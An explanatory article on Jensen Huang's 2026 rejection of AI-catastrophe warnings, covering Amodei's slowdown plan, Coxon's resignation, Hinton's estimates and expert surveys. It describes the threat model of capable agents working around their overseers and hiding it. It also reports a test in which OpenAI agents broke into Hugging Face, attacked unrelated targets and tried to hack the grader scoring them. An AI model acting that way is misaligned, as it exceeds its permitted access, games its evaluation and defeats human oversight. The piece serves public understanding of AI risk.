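# Jensen Huang's September 2026 dismissal of Anthropic's warnings of AI catastrophe

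## Who are Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei, and what had Anthropic warned of?

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose chips most developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of those developers. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 12 September Amodei published an essay asking the AI industry, including Anthropic, to improve its models more slowly, arguing that work on controlling them was falling behind. He made the same case the next day on the CBS television programme "Sunday Morning". On 20 September Huang said on the same programme that there was a "0% chance" of 2030 being the end of the world, and called such warnings from company leaders irresponsible.

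Coxon wrote about human extinction and gave a date, while Amodei wrote about how fast AI should advance and the damage that badly controlled systems might do if it advances too fast. A good answer to one claim may not answer the other.

### The two men and their companies

Huang founded Nvidia with two other engineers in 1993 and has run it almost ever since. The company started out making graphics processing units, chips that draw images for video games by doing many simple calculations at once. Training neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, takes much the same arithmetic, and AI researchers began using Nvidia's chips for it in the 2010s. Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips, but most leading models still depend on Nvidia's. Nvidia therefore sells to nearly every company discussed here, including Anthropic, in which it has also invested. Bomey (2026) pointed out in the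 Axios report *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang can sell more chips if AI grows and governments restrict it less. Huang stepped down on 12 November 2026 amid controversy over his personal relationships and returned on 23 November, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026). President Trump had urged the board to bring him back, Peck reported in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026).

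Amodei began as a biologist. He moved into AI in 2014, hoping it would speed up the search for treatments, and by 2016 he was also working on the risks of AI. He later led research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. Anthropic builds Claude, a family of AI models that people use as a chat assistant and, increasingly, to write software and carry out other long tasks. The company is a public benefit corporation, which commits to a public purpose alongside profit.

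In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November, Amodei (2026) explained why the company he founded builds a technology he considers dangerous. He argued that several companies and countries can build powerful AI, so one company could not stop it by abstaining. But a careful company that also succeeds commercially, he wrote, can draw others towards its practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In recruitment, for example, he asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then tend to take an interest in the practice. Amodei concedes that this influence is stronger when Anthropic is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

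By most accounts, Anthropic was ahead in the AI race by September 2026. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical commentary for Tech Policy Press, Karpf (2026) described the company as winning, with two profitable quarters in a row and a stock market listing in preparation.

### Frontier AI and the worry about control

Frontier AI models are the most capable at a given time, and only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Engineers train these models rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. In the first stage, pretraining, they have a very large neural network predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and they adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, whenever it predicts badly. In later stages, they give the model tasks, score the results, and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more common.

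The basic safety worry is that training strengthens whatever earns a high score, and a high score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. A model that learns to fool a coding test can look identical, for a while, to one that learns to write correct code. Nobody can yet read a model's parameters well enough to be sure which they have. Researchers call the attempt to make a model's behaviour match its makers' intentions "alignment", and call a model that falls short "misaligned".

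In a chatbot, the usual result of misalignment is a bad answer, which a person can ignore. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, with little supervision, so its mistakes are actions it has already taken, such as deleting a file, sending a message or using a login it was never meant to use. The argument for catastrophe extends this to much more capable agents, and it does not assume that they are conscious or hate anyone. Such an agent might pursue a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended. More computing power and wider access would help with almost any goal, and a human who can correct the agent or switch it off would be an obstacle. A capable enough agent might therefore work around its overseers and hide that it was doing so. If it were also better than they are at hacking, planning and persuasion, they might not be able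 to recover control.

Every step of that argument can be disputed. A system can behave badly without resisting correction, and the last steps depend on abilities that critics may doubt any system will have soon. For many years the argument also rested mostly on reasoning about hypothetical machines, but that has changed somewhat. In a statement on the Paris AI summit of early 2025, Anthropic cited its own research as evidence that models can "deceive their users and pursue goals in unintended ways", even after training that looks harmless, unless developers take great care.

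The largest real case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and they broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, published an investigation of the incident in August. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents acted together against targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their performance. The attempt on the grader fits the pattern described above, in which agents pursue a score by means their makers never intended. Nobody was hurt, but the incident strongly influenced Amodei.

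### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced on X on 8 September that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He accused both companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence" (AI that far exceeds human abilities and can build its own successors) and of "gambling with our lives".

Coxon's second post, which Bomey quotes, spread most widely. In it he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

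That sentence reports other people's belief that something *could* happen. Coxon did not write that AI will kill everyone by 2030, or that it probably will, and the post gives no probability. The title of Kanchwala's (2026) report for India's Free Press Journal, *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, repeats the prediction but leaves out the people Coxon attributed it to. Most of Coxon's complaint was about how the companies make decisions. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, though not fake. He argued that researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems. Kanchwala reports that Coxon also wanted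 more coordination across the industry.

The reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was not leaving, is stronger evidence of what "the people building AI" believe than the word of one departing employee. Hubinger wrote the next day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

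Hubinger's figure is his personal estimate, and neither Amodei nor Anthropic put it forward. It covers roughly the period to 2036, several years beyond Coxon's "end of the decade", and he gave no calculation for it in the post. The exchange shows that at least one person with direct responsibility for the problem at a leading company puts the chance of extinction above one in ten and was willing to say so under his own name. It does not show whether he is right, and the views of two people may not represent the industry.

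Huang was already pushing back at a Goldman Sachs conference on Thursday 10 September. He said there was so much talk about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, and asked what better way there was to create demand "than to create a problem". Bomey reported the remark alongside Coxon's resignation, though the words quoted are about cybersecurity, not extinction. Huang had been blunt about extinction since at least July, when he told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense".

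### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Amodei had been writing about the dangers of AI all year. In a 38-page essay in January, Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used its own phrase, "civilization-level damage", to summarise what the essay warned could follow without quick and sensible intervention. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) noted that the essay also criticised AI "doomerism", which Amodei thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and had often relied on exaggerated language. In June Amodei published an essay on policy, and Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models with it.

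Until then, Amodei had mostly asked for more work on safety. On Saturday 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he asked AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, which he had not thought sensible before. He gave two reasons.

One is speed. Amodei wrote that since roughly the summer of 2026 AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, a process usually called recursive self-improvement. Models write code and run experiments for the company that made them, which helps it build a better model sooner, and that model does still more of the work. Finding out whether a new model is safe also takes time, and people do much of that work. If development keeps getting faster and safety testing does not, companies will end up with systems they do not understand. Amodei thinks recursive self-improvement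 should go ahead "very carefully, if at all".

The other reason is the Hugging Face break-in. He said the agents had behaved like a fanatically devoted collective, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack and sacrificing themselves for the group. He granted that the damage was minimal, but feared that within 6 to 12 months a comparable swarm of stronger systems could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expected the possible damage to keep growing after that if AI became more powerful without guardrails. He also did not treat the episode as one competitor's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

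This is the most specific forecast in Amodei's argument, and it is far less severe than the end of the world. It concerns the economic harm a swarm could be capable of causing between about March and September 2027. It assumes, as Amodei says, that capabilities will grow while misalignment stays at a similar level. The forecast fails if developers fix the fault that the July incident exposed, or if defenders' tools improve as quickly as attackers'. Amodei called it a worry and gave no basis for the 6 to 12 months.

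Amodei also explained why he thought a slowdown made sense in 2026 when it had made little sense to him in 2023. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause on the largest AI experiments. Amodei objected that nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In his view, current models show the behaviour that researchers need to study. He believes that delaying critical levels of capability by even a year or two, and spending that time on alignment research, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

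Much hangs on that "if". Extra time helps only to the extent that lessons from today's models carry over to stronger ones, and that the companies spend the time on safety and not on preparing their next product. Amodei's plan has more to say about the second condition than about the first. It has three steps, which he says need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, without waiting for anyone else.
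2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support. Competitors who agree to hold back can fall foul of competition law, so the companies would probably need an antitrust waiver, that is, legal permission to make such an agreement.
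3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach understandings with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies. In his November essay Amodei named China as the country he had in mind and added that the US should keep its export controls on advanced chips.

Embedded evaluators would let outsiders confirm whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down. Without them, the other two steps would rest on trust. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlighted a passage later in the essay that explains the need. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The slowdown itself would come from the second and third steps, which Anthropic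 cannot take alone, so in September it promised to let evaluators in and proposed that everyone slow down together.

Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November he called a full stop or pause infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not get ahead in AI and that its benefits are great, and said he believed companies could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. His position differs from that of Coxon, who had concluded that he could no longer take part.

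Karpf accepted Amodei's premise that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to the remedy. He did not think the AI industry, or the head of the company in the lead, should set the pace.

### The CBS interview, and the odds Amodei has given

Amodei's interview with Jo Ling Kent of CBS aired on Sunday 13 September, a week before Huang's. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) took its headline from his line "For too long the industry lied", and CBS added in its own words that the lies were about AI risks. The charge, aimed at his own industry, is harsher than the essay's tone would suggest. The rest of what CBS highlighted follows the essay closely. Amodei called the "exponential" growth of AI a "warning sign that we need to slow down", in the words of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). He also asked competitors to accept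 outside evaluators as Anthropic had, in a clip CBS released as *Anthropic CEO calls for competitors to agree to "third-party evaluators"* (2026).

In a 2023 podcast interview with Logan Bartlett, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at between 10% and 25%, counting misuse of AI by people and governments as well as failures of the AI itself. At an Axios event in Washington in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Neither figure is an estimate of human extinction, which would be only one of the outcomes they cover, and neither came with a deadline. The 25% is therefore not directly comparable with Huang's 0%, which was about the world ending in 2030.

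In the November essay, written after Huang's interview, Amodei argued that the probability of disaster depends on what developers and governments do: how carefully they train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He distrusts the usual way of talking about such odds, which treats building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. Good choices can make the risks "very small", he wrote, though never exactly zero. On this view, a single figure, including Amodei's own 25%, means little unless the speaker also says what precautions it assumes.

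Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a post that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and would accept independent evaluators too (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, posted "Dario is right" (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement among the major AI companies, but noted that other forces were still pushing them to speed up. Huang, who sells chips to most of them, had not joined in.

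## What did Huang say in the CBS interview?

Huang gave the interview to Jo Ling Kent, CBS's senior business and technology correspondent, who had interviewed Amodei for the same programme a week earlier. CBS released excerpts on Friday 18 September, and some outlets reported Huang's remarks from these before the interview aired on Sunday 20 September. CBS News' *This week on "Sunday Morning" (Sept. 20)* (2026) lists online sports gambling as that edition's cover story.

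*'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (2026), Hong's article in the business magazine Fortune, quotes Huang's answers at length but omits Kent's questions, so readers have to infer what she probably asked.

### The end of the world in 2030

Huang's best-known answer was about a prediction very close to Coxon's, that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "2030 is not going to be the end of the world," he said, and he put the chance at 0%. That contradicted Coxon, who had written only that AI *could* do this. A small probability, such as one in a thousand, would have been consistent with Coxon's claim.

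Huang contradicted Amodei much less. He did not define "the end of the world", but the phrase suggests human extinction or something near it. Amodei's most specific forecast, about the economic damage a swarm of AI agents could do by September 2027, is far less severe, so someone could accept Huang's 0% and still find that forecast sound. Huang's figure covers only the years to 2030. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% runs to about 2036, so the two conflict only if Hubinger places some of the risk before 2030.

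Huang's reason, according to Hong, was that the industry's dire warnings had no basis in "science". If he is right that the predictions lack evidence, nobody has shown that the world will end by 2030, but he would need a further argument to show that the probability is exactly zero.

Huang also objected to people making such predictions in public. "Scaring people is unnecessary," he told Kent. He also used the word "irresponsible", but reporters placed it differently. Hussein (2026), in the New York Post article *There’s a ‘0% chance’ AI will end the world by 2030*, put "It is irresponsible" directly after the remark about scaring people, while Hong put it after a remark about motives. Huang may have said it twice, or one of the reporters may have shortened the passage. In both versions he was criticising what people say to the public, not safety research, and he argued that AI companies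 should put engineering resources into safety and verification.

Huang's advice would leave the problem with the companies' own engineers. It did not address Coxon's complaint that private companies were deciding such things alone. Coxon had warned the public so that other people would get involved.

In his most personal remark of the interview, Huang said that an end-of-the-world warning from these speakers "makes no sense to me, so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He added, "I don't know what their motives are." He seems to have reasoned that nobody would sincerely build a technology and also warn that it might end the world. But people can do both; Hubinger says he does, and Amodei has published a long explanation of why he does. Huang may not believe them, but the only reason he gave Kent for ruling out sincerity was that the warnings made no sense to him.

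Huang had been more specific at the Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September, where he tied the talk about cybersecurity to product launches. "Who doesn't want their market to be hysterical about their product," he asked, according to Bomey. In the CBS interview, which aired ten days later, he made a broader accusation that covered the end of the world as well as hacking, but he didn't tie it to a particular motive.

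### Speed, and what Huang conceded

Hong reports that Huang called concerns about AI safety legitimate. President Trump had taken a different view in public a few days earlier. On 14 September, he telephoned Huang, who was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and dismissed the dangers of AI as a "hoax". Trump also said that efforts to slow AI down were politically motivated or a Chinese scheme, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

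Accounts of Huang's response differ, even within the technology site The Next Web. *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Huang agreed with Trump. Four days later, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reported that he had not adopted the word "hoax" and had instead called apocalyptic predictions unscientific. Both accounts can be true if Huang agreed with Trump's general view but avoided the word. One CBS clip from the interview had a title about Huang agreeing with Trump on AI. A reader who saw only that title could easily assume that Huang thought there was nothing to worry about, which is not what he told Kent.

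On the pace of AI development, Huang said, "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should." He also said, "If we're compromising safety, that can't happen." He most likely meant that companies must not compromise safety, rather than that they never do, since otherwise he would have had little reason to say "but not faster than we should."

Amodei could agree with Huang's sentence about speed, taken by itself. Nobody argues for going faster than we should, and Amodei's complaint is that companies already are. Huang did not tell Kent how a company would know it had reached the limit. Dina's report of the excerpts makes his meaning somewhat clearer. Huang said that the industry should go as fast as it can regardless of anyone else, and that it would never ship products before they were ready.

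The first of these is a real disagreement with Amodei. Huang apparently wants each company to judge its own limit, while Amodei's plan depends on companies watching one another and agreeing on limits. Amodei thinks a company that slows down alone will lose its place to a competitor.

The second detail is that Huang's rule applies at release. That is sensible for ordinary products, which do most of their harm after a customer has them. But the Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents, so a company could hold back every unready product and still have that kind of accident. To cover it, the rule would have to apply to training and testing too. Huang's wider remark that compromising safety "can't happen" might extend that far, but he did not say what it would require.

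Dina thought Huang had reversed his position. At the All-In Summit, he had advised any company that felt it was out of control to slow down or pause, which Dina thought was close to what supporters of a slowdown were asking for. Going as fast as possible regardless of anyone else seemed to Dina the opposite. But the summit appearance was on 14 September, not in August as Dina wrote, and only four days separate it from the CBS excerpts, which makes a real change of mind less likely. The two statements are also more consistent than Dina allows. In both, a company that has lost control should hold back, and one that has not should continue at full speed. On both occasions, Huang left out any role for outsiders in deciding whether a company has lost control. Amodei had just offered to let outside evaluators into Anthropic to help make that judgement.

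Before the interview, Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Bomey that Huang would be more credible if he spent more time acknowledging other people's fears and "specifically addressing why we should be less fearful". In the CBS interview, Huang acknowledged those fears but did much less to explain why people should be less fearful. None of the answers Hong quotes mentions the July break-in or Amodei's argument that AI is now speeding up its own development.

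### "Relieved of the laws we do have"

Huang told Kent that AI safety is mainly an engineering problem, and that lawmakers should hold companies to existing laws before they rush to write new ones for AI. Trump had said much the same thing that month, arguing that existing criminal and civil law could handle concerns about AI.

Huang then said the companies warning about AI were "actually not asking for more laws" and wanted "to be relieved of the laws we do have". He urged the public not to let them use "this doomsday narrative" to get that relief. The more common accusation is that such companies want more regulation, because large companies can afford to comply with it and small ones cannot.

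Huang did not name the laws in the answers Hong quotes. He most likely meant competition law, because Amodei's plan, published a week earlier, would probably need an antitrust waiver. If so, his charge had some basis in the plan. But he left out that Anthropic had released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models in June, so at least one of the companies was also asking for a new law. Huang introduced the charge with "Go and read between the lines", so it is best taken as his interpretation of what the companies want, not as a report of what they had said.

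### Whom Huang meant

Huang does not name Anthropic, Amodei or Coxon in the answers that Hong, Hussein and Dina quote, referring instead to "they" and "the people who are doing it". Kent may have named someone in a question, since she had recently spoken with Amodei, but CBS did not include a name in its introduction to the excerpts. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026) refers to warnings from "worried industry leaders".

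Other outlets were more definite. Hong opened the Fortune report with Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman and set their views beside Huang's. On the Fox Business website, the headline of Revell (2026), *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, mentioned neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, but browsers and search engines display the page's title as "Jensen Huang dismisses AI extinction warnings from OpenAI, Anthropic". A reader who found the story through a search would therefore think that Huang had answered both companies by name.

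The inference is still reasonable. Huang described people who were warning about the end of the world and asking for legal relief, and in September 2026 few people besides the heads of the leading AI companies fitted the second part. Amodei fits that part best, but he fits the first part badly because he had not predicted that the world would end by 2030. Coxon had come closest to predicting that, but had left the industry and was not asking for legal relief.

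Huang also does not seem to have had Coxon in mind when he spoke of ulterior reasons. The Straits Times reported that at the All-In Summit he had acknowledged the courage of an Anthropic whistleblower, presumably Coxon, while arguing that the panic presented people with a false choice. So Huang seems to have taken a date from a researcher whose courage he recognised and held company leaders responsible for it. Nvidia did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment.

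### How the headlines changed the claim

Most outlets quoted Huang accurately somewhere in their coverage. The changes came in headlines and summaries, which more people read.

Some outlets dropped the 2030 date from Huang's claim, which turned a claim about roughly the next four years into one about all time. Hussein's headline in the New York Post kept "by 2030", as did TMZ's *Nvidia CEO Claims There's A '0% Chance' World Will End From A.I* (2026). TMZ also pointed out the limit, summarising Huang as seeing no chance of an apocalypse, "at least not in the next 4 years". Fortune's summary of Hong's report left out the year and gave him a 0% chance "of AI doomsday". The headline on Dina's article ended with "Now he says 0%", and a longer version on the page had him putting "the risk" at 0%.

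The event changed as well. Huang spoke of "the end of the world", which CBS itself changed to extinction for the broadcast, in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). The change is fair if the subject was Coxon's post, because Coxon wrote about everyone dying. But with the date also missing, readers are left with "zero chance of extinction", a much larger claim than "2030 is not going to be the end of the world". The CBS summary beneath the headline was more careful and referred to predictions that AI could destroy humanity "in a few years".

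The headline on CBS's article about the excerpts also quoted only "as fast as we can" from Huang's sentence about speed, leaving out "but not faster than we should". The title of its evening news clip, CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says we should go* (2026), did the same. This omission probably mattered more than the missing date, because the first half alone makes Huang sound indifferent to safety. It also encourages the reading that Dina published the next morning, that he had abandoned his earlier caution.

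Fortune's headline similarly led with "They must be doing it for ulterior reasons" and left out Huang's admission that he did not know what those reasons were.

### What was new since July

Huang had been dismissing predictions of doom for some time. On Joe Rogan's podcast in December 2025, he called an AI takeover "extremely unlikely", according to eWeek's *AI Isn’t Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia’s CEO Tells Rogan*. He argued that developers were using much of the new computing power to make AI more accurate and easier to control. TechSpot reported that Huang did not answer directly when Rogan asked about Elon Musk's estimate of a 20% chance that AI could destroy humanity.

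Before September, Huang had explained his views most fully in an hour-long interview with Mike Allen of Axios in July 2026. They spoke in Fort Worth, Texas, where the Taiwanese manufacturer Wistron was opening a new phase of a plant that makes AI systems for Nvidia. Huang called both the idea that AI would end humanity and the idea that it would destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense." He wanted Washington to stop letting "science fiction" influence policy. He said the greater danger was scaring workers and companies away from AI, and that policymakers should hear from more than "one or two" chief executives before restricting the technology over things that had not happened.

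Some of Huang's earlier criticism was also about character. TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls fear of mass job losses* (2026) reports that he suggested theorists who speculate about machine consciousness or the "singularity", a supposed point at which AI improves beyond human control, often do so to seem intellectually superior. He also granted that caution was necessary, a concession he repeated to Kent in September.

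The number Huang gave on CBS was new. In July, he had called the idea that AI *is going to* end humanity "complete nonsense." That phrase is in some ways stronger, because it has no date attached and seems to dismiss extinction in any year. But a person can reject that idea and still allow a small chance that AI might end humanity. On CBS he allowed no chance at all, though for a much shorter period. The headlines that dropped the year therefore misreported what he said, but they may not have been far from his opinion, since the July interview suggests he is dismissive about later years too.

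His account of what the companies wanted had also changed. In July he told Allen that some companies hoped the government would help by "creating regulations to their advantage". He named no company then either, as Axios noted. In September he said the companies wanted relief from existing laws rather than new ones. The two accusations are compatible, since an exemption from competition law is also a rule that can work to a company's advantage. But a legislator would guard against the first by refusing to write new rules and against the second by refusing to waive old ones. The most likely reason for the change is Amodei's plan for companies to coordinate, which he published on 12 September, between Huang's two statements.

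## Is there a scientific basis for 0%, or for the higher estimates Huang rejects?

Nobody has measured the probability of an AI catastrophe. Every figure in this dispute, including Huang's 0%, is a judgement, and the people who give figures often have different events and deadlines in mind. Huang made much the same criticism of other people's numbers on "The Ezra Klein Show", a New York Times podcast, three days after CBS broadcast his interview, but he does not seem to have applied it to his own.

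Huang's main target was Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel prize in physics for work that led to modern neural networks. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, and he puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%.

### Huang on "The Ezra Klein Show"

When Ezra Klein raised Hinton's estimate in an interview the Times published on 23 September, Huang answered that it was "not grounded on science" or on research, as Scribner (2026) reported in *Enough predictions*. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," Huang said. He had given CBS a similar reason, but he now also called such predictions "hurtful" and the track record of the people who make them "literally horrible".

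The harm Huang described was mostly to confidence. He told Klein that talk of doom could put young people off college, because they would expect AI to take the jobs they were studying for. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that he also thought alarmism was hurting the industry, including its support in local communities. But the students in Huang's example fear unemployment, which is a separate prediction from extinction. A harmful warning can also be correct, so his objection is about how people should discuss the risk, not how large it is.

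Huang said of Hinton that "all of his predictions have been wrong." His example was Hinton's old advice that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could.

Much of the rest of the conversation was about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Huang blamed two engineering failures by OpenAI, which he said had not isolated the agents properly during the test or told the software which ways of reaching its objective were off limits. If the companies say they cannot contain their experiments, he told Klein, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down". He added that companies that ship unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability.

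This goes further than the rule he had given CBS, which was about releasing products. With Klein he extended it to experiments.

Klein doubted that the companies could police themselves. He cited a letter in which more than 1,300 of their employees said each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Huang rejected the premise, saying nobody was forcing the companies to release anything they had not tested. He said it was new to him for chief executives to want exemptions from competition and product liability law in order to slow down. But he backed the letter's call for outside safety auditors, though he had not mentioned a role for outsiders on CBS. He also said Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most AI companies put 80% into capability. He expected the AI companies' balance to flip, and thought the computing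 power used for evaluation could grow tenfold.

*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026) reported these remarks alongside warnings that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were giving the United Nations at the time. Huang's position is consistent if AI has no realistic path to extinction and engineers can fix its serious faults. Much depends on the second condition, and Hubinger had already written that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. That is close to the admission that should lead to a shutdown under Huang's own rule, although Hubinger was writing about future systems and Huang was discussing current experiments.

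### What Hinton means by 10%

Hinton agrees with Huang about where the number comes from. He told CNN in August 2026 that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess" because there is not enough evidence to calculate a precise probability, Scribner notes. On the BBC's "Newsnight" on 9 September, he said that 10% did not seem unreasonable but that nobody really knew how to make a reasonable estimate, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026). He thinks this is hard because people have never dealt with a technology that may soon be more intelligent than they are.

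In the same interview, Hinton said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of what he said, because if nobody knows how to estimate the probability, he is not in a good position to rule out 1%. He would need an argument for that, just as Huang needs one for zero.

Hinton's argument for taking the danger seriously is the usual one about losing control of capable agents. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes his worry that the intermediate goals an AI sets itself could "cause it to want to get rid of people", even if no person had meant any harm. The argument describes how things could go wrong, but it doesn't provide a probability. To arrive at 10%, Hinton has to judge how likely each step is, and he has no record of similar cases to consult.

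Sources also attach Hinton's figure to different events. 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese article on his exchange with Huang, traces it to 2023, when Hinton spoke of about a 10% chance of catastrophic consequences, and says he raised it a year later. In July 2025 he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, according to the session summary in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). Scribner describes the recent figure as the chance of societal collapse, while Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), drawing on a Wikipedia list, gives his estimate as 50%. Society can collapse without everyone dying, so at least some of these are different estimates.

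Hinton replied to Huang in the Guardian on 13 October. He said he was not predicting anything specific but pointing to a serious risk, and that if you were told a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, "you wouldn't get on the bus". The exact number matters less to him than to Huang because most people would refuse the bus at 5% too. But the comparison only works if the chance of catastrophe is roughly that high, which Huang denies. It also leaves out what people would lose by refusing. A passenger can wait for another bus, but a country that held back AI would give up some of its benefits and might see other countries carry on.

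### What surveys and forecasting panels have found

Researchers have surveyed experts for more than a decade, which reduces the dependence on any single person's view. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey that is now mainly of historical interest. They sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, partly because some people were worried about superintelligent AI while others treated it as science fiction. The experts expected superintelligence to follow within 30 years of machines reaching roughly human level.

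The best-known figures come from a survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences. The research group AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In the 2023 round, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) notes that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

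The question had no deadline. A version limited to the next 100 years produced a mean of 14.4%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that, in response to another question, 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Hinton's estimate is therefore higher than the typical researcher's, but well within the range of the profession. Huang's 0% is also within that range, since some researchers answered 0% even without a 2030 deadline.

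These answers are three years old. AI Impacts described the results of the 2024 round as "coming soon", but Kauk was still using the 2023 results in November 2026. The answers don't reflect what researchers now think about the Hugging Face break-in or about AI that speeds up its own development.

A newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses Huang's deadline of 2030. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk from AI. They gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. Five stayed above 10% even with practical countermeasures: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment,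 and the concentration of power.

The experts' "10% chance of catastrophe by 2030" does not flatly contradict Huang, because the study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A million deaths would be terrible, but it is about one person in 8,000, and a bad enough cyberattack could cause the financial loss without killing anyone. The experts' answers support Amodei's forecast of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage from hacking agents much more than they support Coxon's post about everyone dying.

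| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Examples: over a million deaths or $100 billion lost | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
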